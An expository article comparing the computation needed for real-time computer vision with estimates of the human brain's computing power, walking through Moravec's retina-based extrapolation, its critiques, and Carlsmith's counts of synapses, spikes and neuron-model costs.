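# The computing cost of real-time vision compared with estimates for the human brain

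## What is being compared, and in what units

Computer vision is the branch of computing that extracts information from images, such as which objects a photograph shows or where the edge of a road lies. A program performs real-time vision if it does this for live video and finishes with each image before the next one is due. Engineers can count the arithmetic steps the program carries out on each image, so they can state exactly how much computing it needs. The human brain also processes vision in real time, and for decades researchers in robotics, AI and neuroscience have tried to express its computing power in similar units, often to judge when computers might match it. They can't measure the brain's computing power directly, so they have to infer it, either from the number of cells and signals in the brain or from the amount of computing used by a program that does some part of the brain's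 work.

A program that sorts photographs into a thousand categories, run ten times a second, can need about 1e10 operations per second (a 1 followed by ten zeros, or ten billion). For the whole brain, Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, found a range of 1e13 to 1e17 operations per second plausible. That is between a thousand and ten million times as many as the photograph-sorting program needs. Some of the gap is to be expected, because the brain does much more than sort photographs. It is much harder to say whether a gap remains after allowing for that, and whether such a gap would mean that the brain computes wastefully, that artificial vision needs less computation because it does less, or only that the estimates are poor.

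Besides performing operations, a visual system uses energy, takes time to respond, and needs experience before it can do the task at all. It may need little of one and a lot of another, so we cannot infer the other three from its operations per second.

### Instructions, FLOPs and what they leave out

Older estimates of the brain's computing power, including those of the roboticist Hans Moravec, use the computer instruction as their unit. An instruction is an elementary command to a processor, such as to fetch a number from memory, add two numbers, compare them, or jump to another point in the program. A machine rated at 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second) carries out a billion of these each second. The amount of arithmetic this involves depends on the program and the processor. Many instructions only move data, while on recent chips a single instruction can start a batch of additions.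 Any conversion from MIPS to the newer units is therefore rough.

The newer unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. A computer stores a floating-point number much as scientific notation writes it, as significant digits with an exponent, and a FLOP is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two such numbers. FLOPs measure an amount of work, while FLOP/s is the number of operations per second. A program that needs 1e9 FLOPs for each image needs 1e10 FLOP/s to keep up with ten images a second.

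An artificial neural network is a program built from many simple units that each add up weighted inputs. Most of its work consists of multiply-accumulates (MACs), each of which multiplies an input by a weight and adds the result to a running total. Each MAC counts as two FLOPs, so a layer of 1,000 units that each take 1,000 inputs performs a million MACs, or two million FLOPs, every time it runs. Vision researchers often report MACs as FLOPs, so a published figure may be half the true count. This error hardly matters when the figures being compared differ a thousandfold, but it can distort a close comparison between two models.

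FLOPs also differ in how much hardware they require. The standard format uses 32 bits for each number, half precision uses 16, and some chips work with 8. Lower precision allows simpler circuits. Carlsmith cites figures of about 3,000 transistors for digitally multiplying 8-bit numbers and more than 20,000 for 32-bit numbers. He guesses that 8 bits would be enough to model the signals between neurons, since several studies suggest that the strength of a connection carries only a few bits of information. If he is right, a brain estimate of 1e15 FLOP/s implies a smaller machine than the same rate would at 32-bit precision.

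An operation count also leaves out memory and the movement of data. A processor has to store its weights and inputs and deliver them to the arithmetic circuits in time, or the circuits sit idle. When the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich simulated a brain, the connection strengths would have filled 10,000 terabytes, more than he could store, so his program had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step. Carlsmith isolates the arithmetic by assuming that a computer has enough of everything except FLOP/s. He accepts that, as a result, nobody can infer from a FLOP/s estimate alone that a particular computer could do what the brain does.

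### From the eye to the cortex

Vision begins in the retina, a thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, where about 1e8 photoreceptors turn light into electrical signals. About 92 million are rods, which work in dim light, and about five million are cones, which serve daylight and colour vision. Photoreceptors pass their signals through intermediate neurons, chiefly bipolar cells, to the retinal ganglion cells, whose fibres form the optic nerve. Each eye has only about a million ganglion cells, or one for every hundred photoreceptors, so the retina must condense the image before sending it to the brain.

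Most of the signals that serve conscious sight go next to the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay deep in the brain. In higher mammals it has perhaps one to four million neurons, according to *Invariance of visual operations at the level of receptive fields*, which is comparable to the number of fibres leaving the retina. The relay sends its output to the primary visual cortex, or V1, at the back of the head. A 1995 estimate gives human V1 about 140 million neurons on each side, or roughly 3e8 in all. Carlsmith suspects that this is too low, possibly by a factor of ten, because more recent counts in chimpanzees, whose brains are much smaller, are higher. He uses a range of 3e8 to 3e9, which gives V1 between 150 and 1,500 neurons for every fibre in the two optic nerves, far more than it would need just to pass the image on.

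V1 feeds a series of further areas, labelled V2 to V6, along a ventral stream that deals broadly with what things are and a dorsal stream that deals with where they are and how to act on them. Many connections also run from later areas back to earlier ones. Carlsmith found no good count of neurons for the visual cortex as a whole and roughly estimated 1e9 to 1e10. The upper figure seems high to him. *The uniqueness of the human brain* reports only about 16 billion neurons in the entire cerebral cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, and much of the cortex has functions other than vision.

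The usual figure for the whole brain is 86 billion neurons. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced it to a study of four men's brains, from which he calculates that the true average could lie anywhere between 73 and 99 billion. The only other whole-brain study he found, of five elderly women, gives a range of 61 to 73 billion, and he has no clear explanation for the mismatch. All these estimates are within a factor of two of each other, so rounding to 1e11, as Carlsmith does, makes little difference for this comparison.

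Neurons signal to one another mainly by spikes, brief electrical pulses that travel along a fibre to synapses, the junctions with other cells. At 1,000 to 10,000 per neuron, the brain has 1e14 to 1e15 synapses. Each synapse joins two neurons, so if the per-neuron figure includes both incoming and outgoing synapses, every synapse is counted twice and the total has to be halved, as it is in *On human nanoscale synaptome*.

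The average spike rate is less certain. Some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, and many older estimates used an average of 10 or even 100. Carlsmith uses 0.1 to 1, mainly because spikes take energy. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that if cortical neurons averaged 1.8 spikes per second, they would use more energy than the whole brain normally does. Electrode recordings often show higher rates, but they may be biased towards the most active cells.

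### Enough, minimum and equivalent

The claim that the brain's computing power is 1e15 FLOP/s could mean that this speed would be enough to do what the brain does, that anything less would be too little, or that the brain is in some sense equivalent to a computer of that speed.

Carlsmith looks for a number of FLOP/s that would be enough for a computer, given the right software, to perform any cognitive task that a human brain can perform. The question makes sense even if the brain does nothing resembling a FLOP. He compares the exercise to studying an old bridge to learn how many bricks would be enough for a new one. If the old bridge contains 100,000 bricks and stands up, then 100,000 bricks are enough to cross that river. A cleverer builder might need only 20,000, but counting the bricks in the old bridge wouldn't show that.

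It is easier to show that an amount of computation is enough for a task than to show that it is necessary. One working example shows that it is enough, but proving it necessary requires ruling out every method that uses less, including those nobody has thought of. Computer scientists can do this for a few narrow problems, such as sorting a list by comparing pairs of items, but not for recognising a face. For the brain, even the easier claim remains unproven, because nobody has built a working example. The estimates are arguments that a model of a certain size would work if someone built it.

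The amount of work the brain does on a task can be a poor guide to the minimum computation the task requires. Multiplying two 32-bit numbers in one's head takes a vast number of spikes, but a computer does it with one FLOP. Evolution did not shape the brain for long multiplication, and Carlsmith thinks recognizing objects such as predators and food is a better test of what neural tissue can do. Paul Christiano, a technical adviser to his project, expected that for at least some tasks the brain uses most of its resources and its methods are close to maximally efficient. If so, facts about the brain would be evidence about the minimum, but Carlsmith did not investigate the claim.

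Equivalence is the murkiest idea of the three. If the old bridge is steel, asking how many bricks it is equivalent to has no answer until someone explains what the comparison is for. Carlsmith finds four things that people might have in mind when they speak of the brain's equivalent in FLOP/s:

- the FLOP/s needed to do the brain's tasks by any method whatever;
- the FLOP/s needed to do them in a way that resembles the brain's;
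- the FLOP/s needed by a system that realistic training or engineering could actually produce;
- some other analogy between the brain and a manufactured computer.

Estimates of the computation needed to match the brain can differ widely depending on the standard used. For instance, requiring a model to resemble the brain doesn't specify how closely, and a model that reproduces every molecule will need far more computation than one that reproduces only the neurons' spikes.

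When a machine does a visual task with less computation than a brain-based estimate would suggest, its success shows that the smaller amount is enough for that task at that level of performance. That result would show that the brain is wasteful only if the estimate measures the computation the brain actually uses, rather than a generous allowance for what would surely be enough.

### Scaling up from one task

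One way to estimate the brain's computing power is to take a program that needs a known amount of computation and scale that amount up. Carlsmith calls this the functional method, and his calculation from the visual cortex amounts to the following argument.

Premise 1: A machine performs some task at a cost of C FLOP/s.

Premise 2: To perform the task as well as people do, it would need q times as much.

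Premise 3: A certain region of the brain spends a share p of its capacity on that task.

Premise 4: That region makes up a share f of the whole brain.

Premise 5: The rest of the brain's work would cost a computer as much, per unit of brain capacity, as this task does.

Conclusion: A computer with B FLOP/s would be enough to match the whole brain, where

B = (C × q) / (p × f)

B, the estimate for the whole brain, is the computation needed to do the task at human level divided by the share of the brain that the task occupies. As an invented example, suppose a program follows a ball through a video at 2e9 FLOP/s, and following it as well as a person does would need five times as much, or 1e10 FLOP/s. Suppose also that a region with 2% of the brain's neurons uses a quarter of its capacity to follow moving objects. The task then occupies 0.25 × 0.02 = 0.005 of the brain, and B is 2e12 FLOP/s.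 If the region in fact uses only 0.25% of its capacity for the task, B rises to 2e14 FLOP/s, with no change in the program or in what is known about the rest of the brain.

Engineers can count C for any program. The share f depends on whether one measures neurons or mass. The cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain with a large role in controlling movement, holds about 80% of the brain's neurons but only about 10% of its mass. The cerebral cortex holds 19% of the neurons and some 82% of the mass. A cortical region's share of the brain can therefore be several times larger by mass than by neuron count, and using the larger share gives a smaller B. The assumption that other brain tissue would take as much computing to match may also be wrong, since a region specialised for one job may be simpler, or more tightly optimised, than the rest.

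Estimating q means deciding what human-level performance is and then estimating how much computing a system that may not exist yet would need. If q and p are each uncertain by a factor of a hundred, B is uncertain by a factor of ten thousand.

The share p is the weakest of the four, partly because no fixed patch of cortex belongs to a single task. *Glaucoma* describes how feedback connections let neurons in the visual system take on different roles according to the task. Carlsmith suggests the share of spikes, or of the energy spent on signalling, as a loose guide to p. He also doubts whether p is well defined, and asks what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. If image classifiers relate to the visual cortex as wheelbarrows do to horses, choosing a cautious value for p will not fix the estimate, because the fraction itself may not be well defined.

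## Moravec's calculation from the retina

Hans Moravec based his estimate on the retina because neuroscientists understand it better than almost any other neural tissue, and because roboticists had already written programs that do similar work. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he treats each of the million fibres in the optic nerve as signalling a difference in light in one small patch of the image, either between neighbouring places (an edge) or between one moment and the next (motion). By his account, the whole retina makes a million of these detections about ten times a second.

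He estimates that a robot-vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection. Matching the retina would therefore take

1e6 detections × 100 instructions × 10 per second = 1e9 instructions per second

or 1,000 MIPS. He gives the brain a volume of 1,500 cubic centimetres, about 100,000 times that of the retina, and multiplies again:

1e9 × 1e5 = 1e14 instructions per second

or 100 million MIPS. He expected cheap computers to reach this speed in the 2020s.

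In the formula for scaling up from one task, C is 1e9 and f is 1/100,000. Moravec in effect sets q and p to 1, assuming that the program detects edges and motion as well as the retina does and that the retina does nothing else. He also has to assume that matching the rest of the brain would take as much computation per cubic centimetre as matching the retina.

### What a hundred instructions can do

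A digital image is a grid of numbers, each giving the brightness of one point, or pixel. Brightness changes sharply at an edge, so a program can find edges by subtraction. One standard method, the Sobel filter, works on the 3-by-3 block around each pixel. It adds up the three pixels on the right, counting the middle one twice, does the same on the left, and subtracts one total from the other. If the left and middle columns have a brightness of 10 and the right column 50, the right total is 50 + 100 + 50 = 200, the left total is 10 + 20 + 10 = 40, and the difference is 160. In a block of uniform brightness, the difference would be zero. The filter repeats the calculation with the top and bottom rows, adds the sizes of the two differences, and marks an edge if the sum passes a threshold.

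Each direction takes four additions, two doublings and a subtraction. Combining the two results takes about four more operations, for a total of 18 per pixel. A more general program would store the filter as two grids of nine weights, zeros included, and perform 18 multiply-accumulates. That is 36 FLOPs, or 40 after combining the results. The instruction count is higher because the processor also has to fetch the numbers. If the program fetches a pixel, fetches a weight, multiplies, adds and advances a counter for each of the 18 weights, it uses 90 instructions, and combining the results brings the total to nearly 100.

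Many ganglion cells do something closer to subtracting a local average. Light in the centre of such a cell's patch excites it and light in the surrounding ring inhibits it, or the reverse. A program can imitate this by subtracting the average of a 5-by-5 block from the block's central pixel. Doing this directly takes 24 additions, a division, a subtraction and a comparison for each pixel. A more efficient program keeps running totals, adding the pixels that enter the block as it moves and subtracting those that leave. It needs about seven operations per pixel, whatever the size of the block.

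The simplest motion detector subtracts a pixel's brightness in the previous frame from its current brightness and checks the size of the difference. This takes three operations but detects only change, not direction. To find the direction of movement, a program can compare two neighbouring patches, A and B. It multiplies A's earlier brightness by B's current brightness, then subtracts the product of B's earlier brightness and A's current brightness. If a spot of brightness 1 moves from A to B across a black background, the result is 1 × 1 − 0 × 0 = 1. Movement from B to A gives −1. Each pair of patches takes three operations, so computing 25 pairs and adding the results to reduce the effect of noise takes 99.

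A hundred instructions is therefore a reasonable estimate for a small filter written in an ordinary way. The arithmetic alone takes only 7 to 40 FLOPs per edge, so ten million detections a second would need 7e7 to 4e8 FLOP/s.

Moravec (1976), in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, reported that a carefully hand-coded averaging filter took at least 10 seconds on a picture of 256 by 256 pixels. His computer, a PDP-10 mainframe, executed roughly one instruction per microsecond, so the filter used about 150 instructions per pixel. Moravec (2000), in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, estimated that a well-coded detection takes "a few hundred" instructions, though he still rated the retina at a little over 1,000 MIPS.

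The choice of hardware and programming language can matter more than this. In 1976 Moravec estimated that the same work in interpreted Lisp, a high-level language convenient for AI research, would need 10 to 100 times as many machines, while purpose-built circuits would need far fewer components. In the 1998 paper he estimated that a general-purpose machine is less efficient than a specialised one by a factor of ten or more. C therefore depends on who writes the program and what it runs on, even for a task as simple as finding edges.

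### How the estimate grew

In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that he made his first estimate in the early 1970s by comparing switching operations in the brain with those in computer circuits, and arrived at about 1e12 operations per second. AI researchers at the time used machines of about 1 MIPS, which were a million times too slow by this estimate.

The 1976 essay reached a similar gap by way of vision. Moravec assumed that the visual cortex computes as intensively as the retina, and judged it to be a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that applies one simple operation to the image. With a million fibres and ten images a second, the visual system would perform

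1e6 × 1,000 × 10 = 1e10 simple pixel operations per second.

The PDP-10 took 160 seconds to apply one such operation to a million pixels, which made it 1.6 million times too slow. Moravec then lowered this factor to 100,000 because a program can skip operations on parts of the picture where they aren't needed. If a PDP-10 runs a million instructions per second, the estimate for the visual system is about 1.6e12 instructions per second before the reduction and 1e11 after it.

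His adviser, John McCarthy, thought that existing computers were fast enough for human-level AI and that the field lacked only theoretical breakthroughs. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), a sharp reply kept in McCarthy's computer directory, raises the possibility that the ideas of the time would fail to produce human-level vision even with a billion times the processing power, and that good programs might achieve it on the computers of the day. It also argues for a larger reduction than Moravec's factor of 16 for skipping unnecessary operations.

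The reply's most effective point is that if Moravec lacked only speed, he could run the brute-force method slowly on one picture and show that it worked. By his figures, a PDP-10 would take 160,000 seconds, or less than two days, to apply all thousand operations to a single million-pixel image. He had already used several times that much computer time.

This is a strong objection to blaming slow computers for the lack of progress, but it does not change the estimate for real-time vision. Slow computers also make it harder to find the right program. Moravec described this problem in the 1978 version of a related essay, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec, 1976). His own program for steering a vehicle around obstacles took several minutes to process each frame, and he often needed tens of frames to see whether a change had helped. Many promising ideas would have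 lengthened a test from hours to days or weeks.

In the mid-1980s Moravec redid the calculation for his book *Mind Children* (1988), starting from the known functions of the retina. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) restates the results as 1e9 computations per second for the retina, about the power of a Cray 2 supercomputer, and 1e13 for the brain. He recalled in 2004 that he had scaled up from the retina to the brain by the number of neurons. But the figures he used in 1998, 1e8 neurons in the retina and 1e11 in the brain, give a factor of only 1,000 and a brain estimate of 1e12, so his recollection does not explain the other factor of ten.

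Zadrozny (1996), in *Natural Language Processing*, lists further figures from Moravec's earlier work, including 1 million MIPS (1e12 instructions per second) for the human visual system and 10 million MIPS for the whole brain, which would make vision a tenth of the total. The figure for vision is close to the 1976 figure before the reduction.

For his next book, *Robot*, Moravec scaled up his retina figure by volume instead of neuron count, reasoning that neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. This raised his estimate for the brain from 1e13 to 1e14, though his figure for the retina stayed the same.

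The computer scientist Ralph Merkle made a similar calculation in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain* (1989). He assumed that each of the retina's million ganglion cells compares centre and surround 100 times a second, and that each comparison takes 100 additions, which gives 1e10 additions per second for the retina. Because his sources put the number of neurons in the brain anywhere from 1e10 to 1e12, he multiplied by 100 to 10,000 and reached 1e12 to 1e14 for the whole brain. He noted that this agreed well with Moravec's estimate, but the agreement provides little independent support because Merkle used the same method and thanked Moravec for comments. He also took his figures for the ganglion cells from Tom Binford, a vision researcher whom Moravec had thanked for help with the 1976 essay.

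### Robot vision from 1 to 10,000 MIPS

Besides the retina, Moravec drew on some thirty years of experience in computer vision, and he summarised what programs could do at each level of computing power.

| Computing power | What a program can do | Moravec's evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 MIPS | Track a white line, or a white spot on a mottled background | Early real-time vision programs |
| 10 MIPS | Follow complex patches of grey | Smart bombs, cruise missiles, early self-driving vans |
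| 100 MIPS | Follow moderately unpredictable features, such as roads | Long drives by Navlab, a self-driving vehicle |
| 1,000 MIPS | Sense the rough three-dimensional layout of a place | Stereoscopic vision programs, including his own |
| 10,000 MIPS | Find three-dimensional objects in clutter | Programs that pick parts from a bin, and high-resolution stereo vision |

Nobody had run the last task at full speed. Moravec inferred how much computing it needed from demonstrations that took about an hour at 10 MIPS, or 3.6e10 instructions. A 10,000-MIPS computer would take 3.6 seconds to do the same work, which might suit a robot arm but is far too slow for live video. Processing at the 1,000-MIPS level was also slower than video. Moravec reported in 2000 that his mapping program could process a little more than one stereoscopic view per second at that speed, enough for a robot moving slowly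 indoors.

According to the table, a computer can follow a road with a tenth of the computing power that Moravec assigns to the retina, although a human driver needs the retina and a good deal of the brain. Part of the difference comes from the narrowness of the machine's task. The program only has to locate the road, so it can ignore most of what a person would see and doesn't need to check a million points for edges ten times a second. The retina has to supply signals for reading, recognising friends and catching a ball, whatever the person is doing.

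Moravec also used his conversion factor to compare robots with animals. By his estimate, a 100-MIPS vehicle such as Navlab had the same computing power as a housefly, which has about 100,000 neurons, although Navlab could do very little of what a fly does.

### What else the retina does

Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, found the argument provocative but complained that Moravec had not tried to anticipate objections. An obvious objection is that the retina does more than detect edges and motion.

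The retina adjusts its sensitivity so that the eye can work in both moonlight and full sun. It also partly compensates for its own delay. Photoreceptors take tens of milliseconds to respond, so the signals from a moving object would lag behind its true position, but the activity of some ganglion cells shifts towards the object's leading edge. Other ganglion cells fire when a regular series of flashes stops, at the time the next flash was due.

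Moravec's edge filter does none of this. Some of the missing functions may take little computation to add. For example, a program could imitate a simple form of light adaptation by dividing each pixel's brightness by its running average, which takes only a few operations. It is harder to guess how much computation the others need, because researchers first need a program that responds as the ganglion cells do. Neural networks trained to predict the cells' spikes offer a more direct test. A robot may not need all of these abilities, but without them the program matches only part of what the retina does, so 1e9 is not a figure for the whole retina.

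The rate of ten images per second is also doubtful. People can see a light flicker at several tens of flashes per second, so the retina must pass on changes much faster than ten times per second. In the 1976 essay, Moravec attributed the detection of faster flicker to "special operators", but he added nothing to the total for them. Using Merkle's rate of 100 comparisons per second would raise Moravec's estimate for the retina to 10,000 MIPS and his estimate for the brain to 1e15 instructions per second. A program might avoid some of that computation by updating only the parts of the image that change.

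### From the retina to the whole brain

Moravec's factor of 100,000 between brain and retina does not follow from his measurements. In the 1998 paper he describes the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick. A full square centimetre of that thickness has a volume of 0.05 cubic centimetres, and the brain is 30,000 times as large. A factor of 100,000 would require a retina of only 0.015 cubic centimetres. In a 2000 article he describes a patch a tenth of a millimetre thick and two centimetres wide, which comes to 0.04 cubic centimetres if it is square. In the same article he rates neural tissue at 50,000 MIPS per gram. At that rate, a retina equivalent to 1,000 MIPS would weigh 0.02 grams, and a 1,500-gram brain would weigh 75,000 times as much.

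The actual human retina is larger than any of these. It lines most of the inside of the eyeball, an area of roughly 11 square centimetres. At Moravec's two thicknesses, its volume would be 0.11 to 0.55 cubic centimetres, and the brain would be about 2,700 to 14,000 times as large. A retinal weight of 0.4 grams is consistent with these volumes and gives a ratio of brain to retina of 3,750. The million ganglion cells are spread over the whole retina, so the scaling should use the volume of the whole retina, not that of a small patch. Correcting the size alone would reduce Moravec's brain estimate from 1e14 to between about 3e12 and 1.4e13.

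Volume is only one possible basis for scaling from the retina to the brain, so the table below scales up the retina's 1e9 instructions per second by a different measure each time. The retina's energy use and number of synapses are assumptions. At the brain's average rate per gram, a 0.4-gram retina would use about 7 milliwatts, and the upper figure allows for the retina's unusually high energy use. The synapse count assumes an average of ten per neuron, because most retinal neurons are photoreceptors, which have few connections compared with cortical cells.

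| Measure | Retina | Brain | Scaling factor | Brain estimate (instructions per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 1e8 | 1e11 | 1e3 | 1e12 |
| Energy | 7 to 20 milliwatts | 25 watts | 1e3 to 4e3 | 1e12 to 4e12 |
| Mass | 0.02 to 0.4 grams | 1,500 grams | 4e3 to 8e4 | 4e12 to 8e13 |
| Volume | 0.015 to 0.55 cubic centimetres | 1,500 cubic centimetres | 3e3 to 1e5 | 3e12 to 1e14 |
| Synapses | 1e9 | 1e14 to 1e15 | 1e5 to 1e6 | 1e14 to 1e15 |

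The estimates span a factor of a thousand, although they all begin with the same program and the same retina. Choosing between them requires deciding which property of neural tissue determines how much computing it does. Counting neurons probably gives too low a figure, because it treats a photoreceptor as equal to a cortical cell with thousands of synapses. Volume includes blood vessels, supporting cells and the long fibres that connect distant parts of the brain, whereas connections within the retina are short. Scaling by synapses arguably gives too high a figure for the brain, even though synapses may seem closer to units of computation. Photoreceptors and bipolar cells signal with continuously varying voltages instead of spikes, so their synapses are active much of the time, while a cortical synapse may go a second or more without receiving a spike. Energy use reflects activity better,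 but the retina uses much of its energy to sense light, which the rest of the brain does not do.

The retina is also a specialised tissue, so it may be a poor guide to the rest of the brain. It repeats a few kinds of circuit across the whole image and does little learning compared with the cortex. It also has to be thin and transparent, because light passes through its other layers before reaching the photoreceptors. If its circuits are unusually tightly packed for that reason, the average cubic centimetre of brain does less computing than the same volume of retina, and Moravec's estimate is too high. The estimate would be too low if the cortex does work that is harder to imitate, such as combining signals from many sources and changing its own connections.

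Moravec's case for treating retinal and brain tissue alike rests on natural selection. He argued in 1976 that animals with needlessly large nervous systems would be at a disadvantage because neurons use energy, and he pointed out that the circuits biologists had mapped were efficient and clever. This is a good reason to doubt that most of the brain is idle, but it does not show that matching a cubic centimetre of retina would take as many instructions as matching one of cortex, since both tissues could be efficient at very different jobs. By 2000 Moravec was calling the step from retina to brain a "risky extrapolation", to be used until something better came along.

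### Chess and memory as checks

Moravec offered two further pieces of evidence for his estimate of 1e14 instructions per second. One was Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, and chess programs on ordinary computers used about 16,000 instructions per position. Moravec therefore rated Deep Blue, for chess only, at about 3e12 instructions per second, or one-thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. He thought Kasparov could plausibly apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one-thirtieth, and concluded that the close match between Kasparov and Deep Blue supported his estimate.

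Moravec had no separate way to measure Kasparov's efficiency. If he had put the brain at 1e13, the efficiency would have come out at about a third, and at 1e16 it would have been about one in 3,000. Neither is absurd enough to rule out. The result also depends on Deep Blue's method. If a better program played equally well while examining a tenth as many positions, the chess figure would fall tenfold without any change in Kasparov's brain.

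Moravec's other check used memory. He supposed that each of the brain's 1e14 synapses stores about one byte, for a total of 100 million megabytes. He had observed that computers tend to have about one megabyte of memory for every MIPS, so a brain with that much memory ought to have about 100 million MIPS. But the one byte per synapse was a guess, and the ratio comes from what computer buyers find useful, which gives no strong reason to expect the same balance in a brain. Moravec himself noted that some machines depart widely from the ratio, with video processors having far more speed for their memory and automatic data libraries far less.

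### A thousand neurons at a time

Dividing 1e14 instructions per second among 1e11 neurons gives each neuron 1,000 instructions per second. Moravec accepted that this was probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can produce 1,000 finely timed pulses in a second. His estimate was for very efficient programs that imitate the combined function of groups of about a thousand neurons, with a million instructions per second for each group.

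The retina shows how such a reduction in computation is possible. Moravec's program uses 1,000 instructions per second for each ganglion cell's output, or ten for each of the about a hundred neurons behind it. It gets roughly the same result as the circuit by subtracting one brightness from another, without modeling the individual cells. A simulation that updated all 1e8 retinal neurons a thousand times a second would need at least 1e11 instructions per second, a hundred times Moravec's figure, even with only one instruction per update.

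When Moravec scales up from the retina to the brain by volume, he raises his estimate from ten instructions per neuron to 1,000, on the grounds that the brain's neurons are larger. A larger cell may well have more connections and do more work, but he does not show that the work grows in proportion to the cell's size.

Programmers can replace the retina's circuits with a short calculation because they have a good idea of what those circuits compute. Nobody knows what most of the brain computes, so nobody can write an efficient program for it or count the instructions that program would need. Moravec observes that almost all nervous systems contain groups of a thousand neurons, but not every group necessarily has a simple job that a program could do more efficiently. The gain in efficiency could be even larger than in the retina for groups that do. But if a group's behaviour depends on the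 details of each cell, a program may have to simulate the neurons one by one, and 1,000 instructions per second for each would probably not be enough.

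## Estimates from counting neurons and synapses

Nobody can yet write Moravec's kind of program for most of the brain, so most estimates instead count cells and the signals passing between them, and assign a number of FLOPs to each event. Carlsmith calls this the mechanistic method and uses it to get his range of 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s for the whole brain.

The method works only if a model can leave out most of the chemistry inside a neuron. Carlsmith thinks it can, because an event inside a cell matters to a task only if it changes the signals the cell sends to other cells. A model that produces the same outgoing signals from the same incoming ones would therefore do the cell's job. Most of the computation should then go into working out what each arriving spike does to the receiving cell, when that cell fires, and how both change with learning.

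### The price of a spike

Carlsmith's figures for synapses and firing rates give the number of spikes that arrive at synapses each second:

1e14 to 1e15 synapses × 0.1 to 1 spike per second = 1e13 to 1e15 spikes through synapses per second

A neuron maintains a voltage across its outer membrane and fires when this voltage rises high enough, typically to about 15 millivolts above its resting level. Each arriving spike raises or lowers the voltage by an amount that depends on the strength, or weight, of the synapse. A program can imitate this by adding the weight to a running total, which takes one FLOP. A multiply-accumulate takes two, but no multiplication is needed here because a spike either arrives or doesn't.

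Carlsmith's estimate ranges from 1 to 100 FLOPs per spike. The effect of a spike on the receiving cell changes over some 20 milliseconds as channels in the membrane open and close, and the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allowed 40 FLOPs per spike to model this. Carlsmith adds a margin for other complications, such as the unreliability of synapses. The chance that a spike releases any chemical signal ranges from under 10% to over 90%. Imitating this probably adds little to the estimate, since drawing a random number takes few FLOPs.

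Multiplying the low figures together, and then the high ones, gives the range:

1e13 spikes × 1 FLOP = 1e13 FLOP/s

1e15 spikes × 100 FLOPs = 1e17 FLOP/s

The estimate reaches either end of the range only if all three inputs are at their extremes. Intermediate values of 3e14 synapses, 0.3 spikes per second and 10 FLOPs per spike give about 1e15 FLOP/s.

A model that matched the brain would also need computation for learning new tasks. Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOPs per spike for this too. Simple rules that strengthen or weaken a synapse according to the activity on either side of it take perhaps 3 to 5 FLOPs per update. The usual method of training artificial networks takes about twice as much computation as running them without learning. Slower changes add little, since in two weeks adult mice replace only 3% to 5% of the tiny outgrowths that carry many of their synapses. Carlsmith still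 regards learning as one of his largest uncertainties. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording suggested to him that the brain might also tune the channels in its membranes, which far outnumber its synapses.

Carlsmith's estimate includes no computation for the brain's other kinds of signal. Many are slow or reach whole groups of cells at once, so they probably take less computation to model. Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, are about as numerous as neurons and would at most double the total if each needed as much computation as a neuron. The case for leaving out electrical synapses, through which current flows directly from one cell to another, is weaker. A model might have to update them every millisecond, and if there were one for every thousand ordinary synapses, they would then need as much computation as all the ordinary ones. Carlsmith leaves them out mainly because neuroscientists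 treat them as minor, though he accepts that neuroscientists may see the brain's other signals as minor partly because of what experiments can measure.

### The price of deciding when to fire

A model must also compute when each neuron fires. The option that requires the least computation is the unit common in artificial neural networks, which adds up its inputs and returns the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. Carlsmith counts this as one FLOP and assumes that the model repeats it every 10 milliseconds.

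Izhikevich's model produces actual spikes and can imitate many firing patterns, such as a neuron that slows down under steady input. It has two variables, the voltage v and a slower recovery variable u, which pulls the voltage back down. With a step of one millisecond, the program replaces them with new values:

new v = v + 0.04v² + 5v + 140 − u + I

new u = u + a(bv − u)

I is the total input, and a and b are constants that differ between types of neuron. When v reaches 30 millivolts, the program records a spike and resets both variables. The update to v takes three multiplications and five additions or subtractions, and the update to u takes two multiplications and two additions or subtractions. The check for a spike brings the total to 13 operations, which matches Izhikevich's figure.

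The Hodgkin-Huxley model is older and more detailed. It calculates how sodium and potassium flow through the membrane as channels open and close. Simulating each tenth of a millisecond takes about 120 FLOPs.

| Model | FLOPs per update | Updates per second | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 1e11 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple threshold unit | 1 | 100 | 100 | 1e13 |
| Izhikevich | 13 | 1,000 | 13,000 | about 1e15 |
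| Hodgkin-Huxley | 120 | 10,000 | 1.2 million | about 1e17 |

The totals cover the same range as the estimates for synapses, although the brain has thousands of synapses for every neuron. This is because the models update every neuron at every step, even if nothing has happened, while a synapse needs no computation until a spike arrives. Christiano suggested that a program could instead collect a neuron's inputs over several steps and then calculate its output for the whole period, which would reduce the computation needed.

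Carlsmith thinks the Hodgkin-Huxley model is probably more detailed than necessary. In a review he cites, simpler models predicted between 60% and 82% of the predictable spikes of pyramidal cells, the main excitatory neurons of the cortex. However, the experimenters injected current straight into the cell body, which bypasses any computing in the dendrites, the branches where most inputs arrive in a living brain.

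### What pushes the estimate up

Carlsmith's range depends on some choices far more than others.

| Change to the assumptions | Estimate for the brain (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|
| Neurons average 10 spikes per second | up to 1e18 |
| Every synapse costs 1 FLOP per millisecond | 1e17 to 1e18 |
| Every synapse costs 100 FLOPs per millisecond | 1e19 to 1e20 |
| Every neuron needs the network fitted by Beniaguev and colleagues | about 2e21 |
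| Every neuron needs the detailed simulation which that network imitates | perhaps 1e24 |

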